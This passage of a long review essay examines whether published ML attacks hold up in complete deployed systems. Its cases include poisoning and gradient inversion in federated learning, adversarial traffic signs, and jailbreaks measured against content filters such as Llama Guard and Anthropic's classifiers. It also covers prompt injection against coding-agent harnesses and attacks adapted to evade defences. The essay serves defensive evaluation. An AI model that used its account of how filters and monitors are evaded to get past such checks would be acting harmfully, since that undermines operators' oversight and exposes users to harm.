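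To study the effect of laboratory data, Arp and colleagues examined an intrusion detector using data from a small test network infected with Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the neural-network detector caught 88.2% of the malicious ones. A simple rule that only counted packets caught 99.6%, because the infection was so conspicuous in the data. This is good evidence that the laboratory test was too easy, but it doesn't show how either method would perform on a real network.

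Neither audit measured the effect of choosing a different threat model. A filter missing from a paper's experiments might have stopped all of the attacks or none of them, and finding out requires rerunning the attacks with the filter in place.

### What outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. They asked respondents who worked on several projects to describe one. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including several about whether third parties could access the project's training data, model and outputs. They then compared the answers with the access that six much-studied attacks require.

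The table gives the share of respondents whose projects allowed outsiders the access each attack needs. It lists evasion twice because evasion attacks that rely on seeing inside the model need much more access than those that don't.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access needed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | To make the model perform badly | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | To make a chosen pattern trigger a chosen output | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
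| Evasion, seeing inside the model | To make the model misjudge an altered input | Model and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, from outside | The same | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | To copy the model | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a record was in the training data | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | To learn other properties of the training data | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

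Every attack was possible against at least one project, and three could in principle affect about a third of the projects. But researchers often assumed that attackers had too much access, both in type and in amount.

Attackers rarely have direct access to training data for poisoning or backdoors, but some companies train on public data that an outsider might alter. Of the 17 poisoning papers in the comparison, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources, while 20.4% took less than 10% and 30.3% took none. These figures do not show whether anyone could tamper with the data unnoticed. For backdoors, third-party models are a more common route. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned such a model, and 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this case.

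For attacks that rely on queries, the survey asked how many queries an outsider could make in total while the model was available. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that the attacks in 8 of the 11 evasion papers needed. Model-stealing attacks often needed more. Those in 16 of the 40 model-stealing papers used between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, and those in another 10 used over 100,000.

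This mismatch is less damaging to the research than it first appears, because a system that allows unlimited queries also allows 1,000. When the higher categories are added up, at least 24% of respondents allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an evasion attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of respondents. They encourage researchers to develop attacks that need fewer queries, but warn against relying on current limits in a security assessment, since companies can easily change them.

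The percentages also include people who skipped questions. About 19% skipped the one about queries. Among those who answered it, roughly 45% allowed no queries and 19% set no limit.

### What practitioners know about their exposure

The survey measured access to models but did not cover filters or monitoring. When a respondent said that outsiders could query a model, the attack's basic requirement was met, but something else in the product might still have stopped it. The finding that research overstates attackers' access therefore doesn't show that companies run the protections that attack papers leave out.

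The survey by Grosse and colleagues also provides little evidence about today's chatbots and agents. They didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many of the projects respondents described had small inputs, with fewer than 1,000 features. They found respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Their stated margin of error of about 6% would be reasonable for a random sample, but it doesn't account for how volunteers may differ from other practitioners.

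Practitioners may not know how exposed their systems are. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could report only the channels they knew about, and that the true threat may be greater. They also asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested guessing, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

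Low concern among practitioners is similarly hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues suggest that practitioners may worry little about attacks because they give outsiders little access. But Apruzzese and colleagues cite 2022 interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, which found that most developers lacked the understanding to secure machine-learning systems in use. Practitioners could also be unconcerned because they don't understand the attacks, and could misjudge their exposure in a questionnaire for the same reason.

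Examining products directly avoids relying on what their makers know. In 2021, Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps that contain machine-learning models and found that 41% did nothing to protect the models, according to Apruzzese and colleagues.

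## Earlier machine-learning attacks re-tested in complete systems

Before language models became the field's main target, researchers repeated several well-known attacks under conditions closer to those of a real product to find out how much the attacks depended on their original test setups. The targets included federated learning, which trains one model across many users' devices, and cars that read road signs.

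### Poisoning a model trained on users' devices

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to selected devices. Each device trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. The server averages the updates into the shared model and starts another round. Google has used this method to train the model that predicts the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard.

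Because the server never receives the training data, an attacker who controls some of the devices can poison the shared model and make it worse for everyone. The attacker can either give a device bad data to train on (data poisoning) or break into the device and rewrite the update it sends (model poisoning). Model poisoning does more damage but requires much more access.

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues compared the assumptions in prominent poisoning papers with the conditions they considered realistic for products used on phones.

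| | Earlier papers | Judged realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in total | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Devices chosen in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Share compromised, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Share compromised, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

This gap is much wider than most that Grosse and colleagues found in their survey of attackers' access. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the devices would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a cost of $25 per phone, so buying that many would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to modify them all and avoid detection. They argue that anyone who could do this could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

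Shejwalkar and colleagues then simulated attacks, including stronger ones of their own, on systems with 1,000 to 34,000 devices. With plain averaging and no defence, data poisoning at the 0.1% limit reduced accuracy on an image-recognition task from 86.6% to 85.1%. Model poisoning at the 0.01% limit reduced it to 82.9%. On a task based on shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with data poisoning and to 76.4% with model poisoning. They call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That is generous given the nine-point loss, because they say elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a product.

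Simple defences did much better. In norm-bounding, the server scales down any update larger than a set limit. With it, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point at the realistic shares of compromised devices. Limiting how much data each device can contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

Small shares of compromised devices do so little damage mainly because the server rarely picks one. In a simulation of handwriting recognition, the server chose 50 of 34,000 devices in each of 500 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of the devices could expect two or three selections during all of training, while an attacker with 20% could expect ten in every round.

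But real systems can use up to 5,000 devices in a round, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. The chance that a round includes at least one compromised device is then

1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 39%.

With plain averaging, an attacker who controls a single device can stop the model from learning, because model poisoning lets them make that device's update as large as they like. The simulations therefore probably understate the danger to a large system with no defence. When defences were used, the number of devices per round made no noticeable difference.

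Shejwalkar and colleagues report that plain averaging was the only method in practical use at the time, because it is efficient. By their own account, then, they showed that a defence that needs little computation would work, but not that products used one. Those products may have had other safeguards, such as checks for tampered phones, and the study assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts.

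The realistic limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs a system of this kind. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and an attacker with a narrower goal may need far fewer devices. They cite earlier work in which one malicious device made a model misclassify a single chosen example every time under plain averaging.

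### Reconstructing private data from updates

Updates can also reveal the data that federated learning is supposed to keep on the device. In a gradient inversion attack, an attacker who sees a device's update starts with a made-up image, computes the update it would have produced, and adjusts the image until the two updates match.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that a leading attack from 2020 relied on knowing the correct label for each private image and the batch-normalisation statistics, which are the average and spread of values inside the network as it processes that batch of images. Devices don't need to share either of these.

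When the attacker had to estimate the statistics, the attack still recovered a batch of 16 tiny images with some details missing, but it could not produce a recognisable version of even one high-resolution image. Withholding the labels also made the results worse. An attacker can work out the label of a single image from the update, but can't tell how many images in a batch share a label, and some labels must repeat in a batch of 16 drawn from only ten categories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some networks don't use the statistics, so withholding them would not help there.

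Huang and colleagues then tested the defences against an attacker who had both pieces of information again, although this was more access than the original attack should have assumed. An earlier paper had suggested deleting the smallest 70% of the values in each update, but had tested this defence against too weak an attack. Huang and colleagues could still recognise images after deleting 90%, and estimated that stopping the attack might take 99.9%, which reduced accuracy by about ten points. Deleting 90% and also disguising the images before training worked better. The disguise blended each image with others and randomly flipped the signs of its pixel values. Batches of 32 images then became almost unrecognisable, and accuracy fell by about seven points.

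Huang and colleagues concluded that defences could stop the best attacks of the time with only a minor loss of accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues soon challenged that conclusion in *Learning To Invert* (2022). They trained a model on separate data to reconstruct private examples directly from updates. They report that this simple adaptive attack broke existing defences for images and text, and that earlier findings had therefore underestimated the risk.

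Attackers have also learned to handle larger batches. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports that two early attacks became less effective on batches of more than eight images, and that the GradInversion method raised that number to 48. However, according to Huang and colleagues, GradInversion's main results also assume that the attacker knows the batch-normalisation statistics. More recently, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that work on large batches, combine leaks from several rounds of training, or recover text from language models. Huang and colleagues advised against batches smaller than 32, but larger batches are not necessarily safe.

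### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Most work on altered signs, though, tested only an object detector, the model that finds signs in each video frame. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether fooling the detector would make a car drive through a stop sign.

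Researchers filmed altered signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then put these rates into a driving simulator, along with software that tracks objects between frames and plans and controls the car's movements. Across five combinations of attack and detector, the detectors missed the sign about 45% of the time on average. Yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph.

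The attacks mostly worked at distances that did not affect whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the sign was still detected in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracking software registered it in time for the car to stop.

Averaging across distances also made some attacks look stronger than they were. The highest success rate, 71.2%, is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five farthest, the same detector always missed an ordinary stop sign too. Its average miss rate for the ordinary sign across all nine ranges was 66.4%, so altering the sign added only about five percentage points.

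Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a complete driving system. They focused on the distances at which missing the sign would affect braking, and on how large the sign would appear to the camera at those distances. On average, the redesigned attacks made the car run the stop sign in about 70% of tests. Testing an old attack in a complete system without letting the attacker adapt it can therefore make the system look safer than it is.

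The original result of zero also depended on the simulator's settings. In a test at 35 mph with different tracking and braking settings, one of the original attacks caused a violation in 18% of runs on average, and its redesigned version did so in 98%. Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. With the original pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

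### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

Most of the same team later tested actual cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four recent car models made by popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector and created each attack using two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' software. Some of the cars recognised only stop signs or only speed-limit signs, which left 30 combinations to test.

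The attack failed on all three drives past the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded on all three in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

The rates reported in the original papers also poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successful combinations used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its paper. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car.

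Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the spot, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds.

This memory affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to fool the car throughout its approach, because one clear view is enough to store the sign. To make the car respond to a fake sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has *m* chances to register a sign and the attack works at each one with probability *x*, independently of the others. The probabilities of success are

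- hiding a real sign: *x*^*m*
- planting a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*.

With *x* at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. Averaging over video frames would score both attacks at 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements from publicly available detectors. For one team's published attacks, the estimated success rate with full access to the detector was 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for planting a fake one. For attacks transferred to other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the figures for planting signs are predictions for systems with this kind of memory.

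The calculation multiplies the chances as if they were independent, but a sticker that fools a car at one moment may well fool it at the next, which would make hiding easier than the formula suggests. Memory also can't fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues' own tests, in which the car that was fooled had the memory feature and the one without it resisted all six attacks.

The road test probably made hiding the sign harder, too. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect the sign. The low success rate is good evidence that these attacks don't work reliably across different cars, but it may understate how often they would work at normal speeds.

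Evtimov and colleagues had noticed a related problem for attackers in the deployed systems they examined. When they used physical objects to fool a vision model, its output varied greatly between video frames, so an object might produce the attacker's intended result in one frame but not in another. They suggest that a system could treat this inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack. Tests on single images would not reveal the inconsistency or the protection it makes possible.

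### Protections that create weaknesses

Part of a complete system can block one attack while making another easier, as the cars' memory does. Attackers may also find simpler methods than the ones researchers usually study. Evtimov and colleagues report that attacks much less sophisticated than carefully computed changes to an image are more likely in practice and just as hard to stop. They cite an experiment in which projected false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made a vehicle stop or leave its lane.

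One natural protection is to reject images of projected or printed signs before they reach the main model. But Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods deployed systems use to reject invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected. These checks are often machine-learning models themselves, and may be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

Complete systems can also make known weaknesses harder to fix. Evtimov and colleagues describe software that relied on stored outputs from an old model. Engineers had to keep that model running until its replacement had processed enough data, and until then an attacker could exploit the old model's flaws. They draw these lessons from their own experience and don't say how often each problem occurred.

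Sometimes the protection itself leaks information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that extract private information through the components around a model, including filters on training data, steps that process the model's inputs or outputs, and filters on users' queries. It found that such attacks can reveal private information at far higher rates than attacks on the model alone.

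Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly identical records from training data, is often a sensible privacy measure because models are more likely to memorise text they have seen many times. Differential privacy is a stronger protection, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record will have only a limited effect on the trained model. Debenedetti and colleagues show that deduplicating the data before applying differential privacy completely invalidates this guarantee, because one record can determine whether others stay in the training set and so may influence the model much more than the guarantee allows.

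A filter on a model's output can cause a similar problem. Some systems stop a language model from repeating passages of its training data, but when the filter blocks a passage, the attacker learns that the passage is probably in that data. Debenedetti and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this to obtain private keys, the secret codes used in encryption, even if the model has not memorised them.

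Testing the model without its filter would miss this leak and understate the risk to the people whose keys were in the data. Removing the filter would close the leak, but the model could then repeat any passages it had memorised. An operator has to measure both risks to decide whether the filter improves privacy overall.

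## Jailbreak experiments with content filters restored

Most jailbreak papers report how often a model gives a harmful answer when nothing outside the model checks the conversation. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested several defences by resending prompts that had worked on undefended models. One defence, a filter that rejects statistically unusual text, worked against only one of the attacks. *JailbreakBench* describes this as possibly the simplest type of test, because the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

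Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They merged five collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates and kept 417. They paired each one with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with one about the history of bomb technology. They used ten attacks on five small open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every attack on every model. Some of the attacks search automatically for wording that works, some disguise the request as code or fiction, and one builds up to the request over several turns.

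The six filters differ just as much. OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard classify harmful content in prompts and answers. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard look for signs of an attack. GradSafe examines how a prompt affects the internals of an open-weight model, so it can't check answers. The last filter is o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model that Xin and colleagues prompted to judge whether a text was harmful.

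The table shows results for six of the attacks on Mistral-7B, one of the open-weight models. It gives the success rate with no filter, as judged by GPT-4, and then the share of attempts in which each filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The bottom row gives the share of harmless requests that each filter wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Success, no filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
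|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% | 0% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 0% | 53% | 8% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% | 2% | 55% | 11% | 1% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 26% | 0% | 38% | 91% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless requests flagged | | 5% | 6% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

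Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier work may therefore have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

### One filter, chosen in advance

Operators have to choose a filter before they know which attacks will arrive. InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon attempt but missed more than half of the AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP attempts. GradSafe did well against PAIR and TAP but missed every CodeChameleon attempt. Picking the best filter for each attack after seeing the results gives a much better score than either filter would achieve alone.

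Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but this result is uninformative because it also flagged every harmless request. Xin and colleagues used it without further training, although its documentation recommends training it on data from the application it protects. A tuned version might flag fewer harmless requests, but it might also miss more attacks.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Prompt Guard, since o3 also caught nearly everything. However, o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and it took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation. Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. An operator could run both, but would then wrongly flag 14% to 20% of these harmless requests, depending on how often the two filters make the same mistakes.

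Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so these false-alarm rates probably don't apply to all of a product's traffic. If they did, they would be much too high for an ordinary product. Many of the errors involved words such as "bomb" or "suicide" in historical or medical questions. A history teacher might run into these errors far more often than someone asking for recipes.

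Llama Guard is probably the best guide to what one affordable filter can do. Six attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 42% to 99% of the time without it, and it missed 0% to 26% of their attempts. This supports a weaker version of Xin and colleagues' conclusion. If a product has a filter as good as Llama Guard and the attacker copies a published attack unchanged, testing the model without the filter gives a success rate that is much too high.

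Small differences in the results deserve little weight because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, OpenAI's filter reportedly caught 57% of the PAIR prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, so at most 43% of attempts could have passed both the prompt check and the answer check, but the published figure is 50%.

### Why the rates can't be multiplied

The share of attempts that a filter misses can overstate the attack's success rate with the filter in place, because it can include requests that the model refused. A refusal is harmless, so the filter's check of the model's answer should not flag it. On the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 27% of attempts using an attack called DeepInception escaped OpenAI's filter, although the attack never succeeded.

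Multiplying the original success rate by the share of attempts the filter misses can also give the wrong answer, because the filter may block successful attempts more or less often than failed ones. For example, 40 of 100 attempts might succeed without a filter, and the filter might block 80 of the 100. The number of successes left would be 8 if blocking is unrelated to success, 20 if every attempt the filter misses is a success, and 0 if it misses only failures.

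If *s* attempts out of 100 would succeed without the filter and the filter misses *m*, the number that both succeed and get past the filter is at least *s* + *m* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *s* and *m*. The range is narrow when nearly every attack succeeds. AutoDAN succeeded 98% of the time on Mistral-7B and Llama Guard missed 13% of attempts, so between 11% and 13% of attempts both succeeded and got past the filter. On GPT-4o, CodeChameleon succeeded 71% of the time and OpenAI's filter missed 41% of attempts, so the range is 12% to 41%.

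Counting the harmful answers left after filtering avoids the problem. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a new attack, JSB, and three older ones. Each attack had ten queries for each of 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then applied Llama Guard to either the final prompts or the final answers.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Llama Guard on prompts | Llama Guard on answers |
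|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 86% | 47% | 28% |
| TAP | 76% | 33% | 23% |
| PAIR | 57% | 32% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 10% | 10% |

Even with Llama Guard in the better of the two places, about a third of JSB's successful attacks still worked. The test doesn't show what would happen with Llama Guard in both places. JSB's success rate could then be anywhere from zero to 28%, depending on how many attacks get past both checks.

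The filter also looks less effective against TAP in Tan and colleagues' results than in those of Xin and colleagues. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 83% of TAP's prompts in a test on the same model, while Tan and colleagues found that it stopped only 57% of TAP's successful attacks when it checked prompts. This gap would be expected if successful prompts were harder to detect, but it could also come from the different requests and settings used in the two studies.

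Another filter in the study by Tan and colleagues cut the success rates of all four attacks to between 1% and 4%. It uses an evaluation model called Jev to score how far an answer complies with the harmful request and how specific it is. JSB uses the same score to select prompts and determine when to stop, so the answers it counts as successes are the ones this filter is most likely to block. The filter's results against the other three attacks, which don't use this score, are better evidence that it works. But Tan and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate with these results, and an attacker who knew about the filter could aim for harmful answers that score just below its threshold.

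### A filter that mostly stops failures

The overlap can be close to the worst case. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied experimental scores, not commercial content filters. Researchers compute these scores from a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt, before it writes an answer, and usually check them by asking whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Luo and colleagues asked whether, among harmful prompts, successful jailbreaks also score higher than failed ones.

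Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote each both plainly and wrapped in a jailbreak. On the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. It also made harmful requests harder to recognise. The harmful prompt scored higher than the harmless one in about 94% of pairs without the wrapper and 80% with it.

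The score did much worse at picking out the dangerous attacks. When a wrapped prompt that succeeded was paired with one that failed, the successful prompt had the higher score in only 22% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The attacks that worked on the model tended to be scored as safer than those that failed.

They then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. Since it blocked 35% of attacks overall, multiplying the rates would predict about 18 remaining successes, but there were 23. The error was larger with a stricter threshold, which flagged about 11% of harmless prompts and blocked 67 of the 100 attacks. Multiplying the rates would then predict 9 remaining successes, but there were 19.

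The filter still helped a little, stopping about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have with the same number of false alarms. Its score also missed useful information in the model's internal activity. When Luo and colleagues trained a score on whether attacks had succeeded, rather than on whether prompts were harmful, it ranked the successful attack higher in 93% of pairs.

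The evidence is more reassuring for Llama Guard, an ordinary content filter. It gave the successful attack the higher score in 51% of pairs, so its detections were almost unrelated to success. On a separate set of 350 jailbreak prompts, the figure was 63%. Simple multiplication might therefore be roughly right, or slightly pessimistic, when Llama Guard checks prompts. But Llama Guard also judged which attacks had succeeded in this study, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

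The sample of 27 successes is small, and an automated judge decided what counted as a success. A second automated judge counted only 14, though the score ranked successes just as badly when that judge's labels were used. Luo and colleagues also found the reversal on a Qwen model, but on a Mistral model the score was about as good as guessing. The study shows that multiplying rates can give badly wrong results, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with the filters companies use.

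### Attacks adapted to the defence

None of the attacks in these three comparisons was designed to evade the filter it was tested against. Even the attack called "Adaptive" adjusts its prompts to the model rather than to the filter, and its unusual text made it one of the easiest to detect. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply especially to attacks not designed to bypass filters.

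Attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing those defences had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences try to prevent prompt injection by changing how the system presents instructions and outside content to the model. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

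This is a serious problem for anyone using results like those of Xin and colleagues to show that filters have made jailbreaks impractical. But the figures from Nasr and colleagues are no better as estimates of everyday risk, because the team tested each defence in isolation and assumed the attacker had a great deal of computing power. Their stated aim was to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break.

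Evading a filter can also make an attack less useful. Xin and colleagues report that some of the more advanced attacks escape detection but succeed less often. Researchers at Anthropic measured a related loss of quality with two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a worse answer than the model could normally give, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce this loss.

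### Filters tested against people who keep trying

Anthropic designed its strongest filters for attackers who adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier that reads the user's prompt and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use in products.

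Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested a later version of this design and three successors. Participants looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

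| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
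| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A classifier that reads the prompt and answer together can detect disguises more easily, because an answer in code words may look innocent without the prompt that set up the code. The final system saves money by starting with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines both scores.

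Like the scores studied by Luo and colleagues, a probe relies on the model's internal activity. Those scores cover only the prompt, while the probe keeps checking as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore helped considerably, while combining two similar classifiers helped only modestly. Multiplying the miss rates of two similar filters would underestimate how often both fail together.

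People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That result is impressive, but the vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the third one, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the original design, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, and the researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between some of the tests.

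Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such method against the final system.

One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.0005%, but whoever finds it can reuse or share it. However, the participants made about 114 attempts an hour, so a vendor that suspends users after repeated blocked requests might have stopped them long before the thirtieth hour.

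Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusals by running it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged about 500 requests per million, compared with 3,800 for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Some of the 500 were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate is lower still. This rate isn't comparable with the 6% that Xin and colleagues found for Llama Guard, because very few ordinary users ask about anything close to a weapon.

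The narrow subject probably makes the task easier too. These classifiers look for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, so strong results there don't show that the same vendor's products resist jailbreaks on other subjects. Tan and colleagues ran JSB against Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 through the company's commercial interface, using a general collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 19% of requests within ten queries and 31% within 40. Those rates are far lower than for most other models they tested, but don't separate the effect of the model's training from that of any filters around it.

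## Experiments that switch an AI agent's protections on and off

When a jailbreak gets past a chatbot's filters, the harm is in the answer itself. Because an agent does harm through its actions, permission limits and other controls outside the model can block those actions even when an attack on the model fully succeeds.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's software should stay secure when the model falls for an injection, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user falls for a phishing email. They don't expect anyone in the foreseeable future to build models that resist every injection.

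Many of these protections are settings, so researchers can run the same attack with a protection off and on and compare the results. A protection that blocks harmful actions may also block useful ones, and researchers can measure that too.

### Nine mechanisms in six coding agents

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding-agent harnesses and found that vendors' default settings varied widely between types of protection. Read-only mode was off by default in 30 of the 31 harnesses known to have it, while limits on external tools were on by default in 22 of 29. The researchers could confirm a filter for injected instructions in only four harnesses.

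They then tested every mechanism except logging in six products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers prepared 23 coding tasks and planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read during the task, such as documentation or a tool's description. Many of the instructions looked like necessary steps in the task. The researchers ran each combination of task, product and setting ten times, and used automated checks to determine whether the attack had taken effect and whether the agent had done the work the user requested.

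The table gives the share of checks passed for products that the researchers could test with a setting both on and off. For automatic approval, "on" is the less protected setting.

| Mechanism | Products | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval (skips confirmation requests) | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
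| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist (permits listed commands) | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist (blocks listed commands) | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction (limits access to files) | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust (restricts a project's own settings and instructions until the user trusts it) | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
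| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

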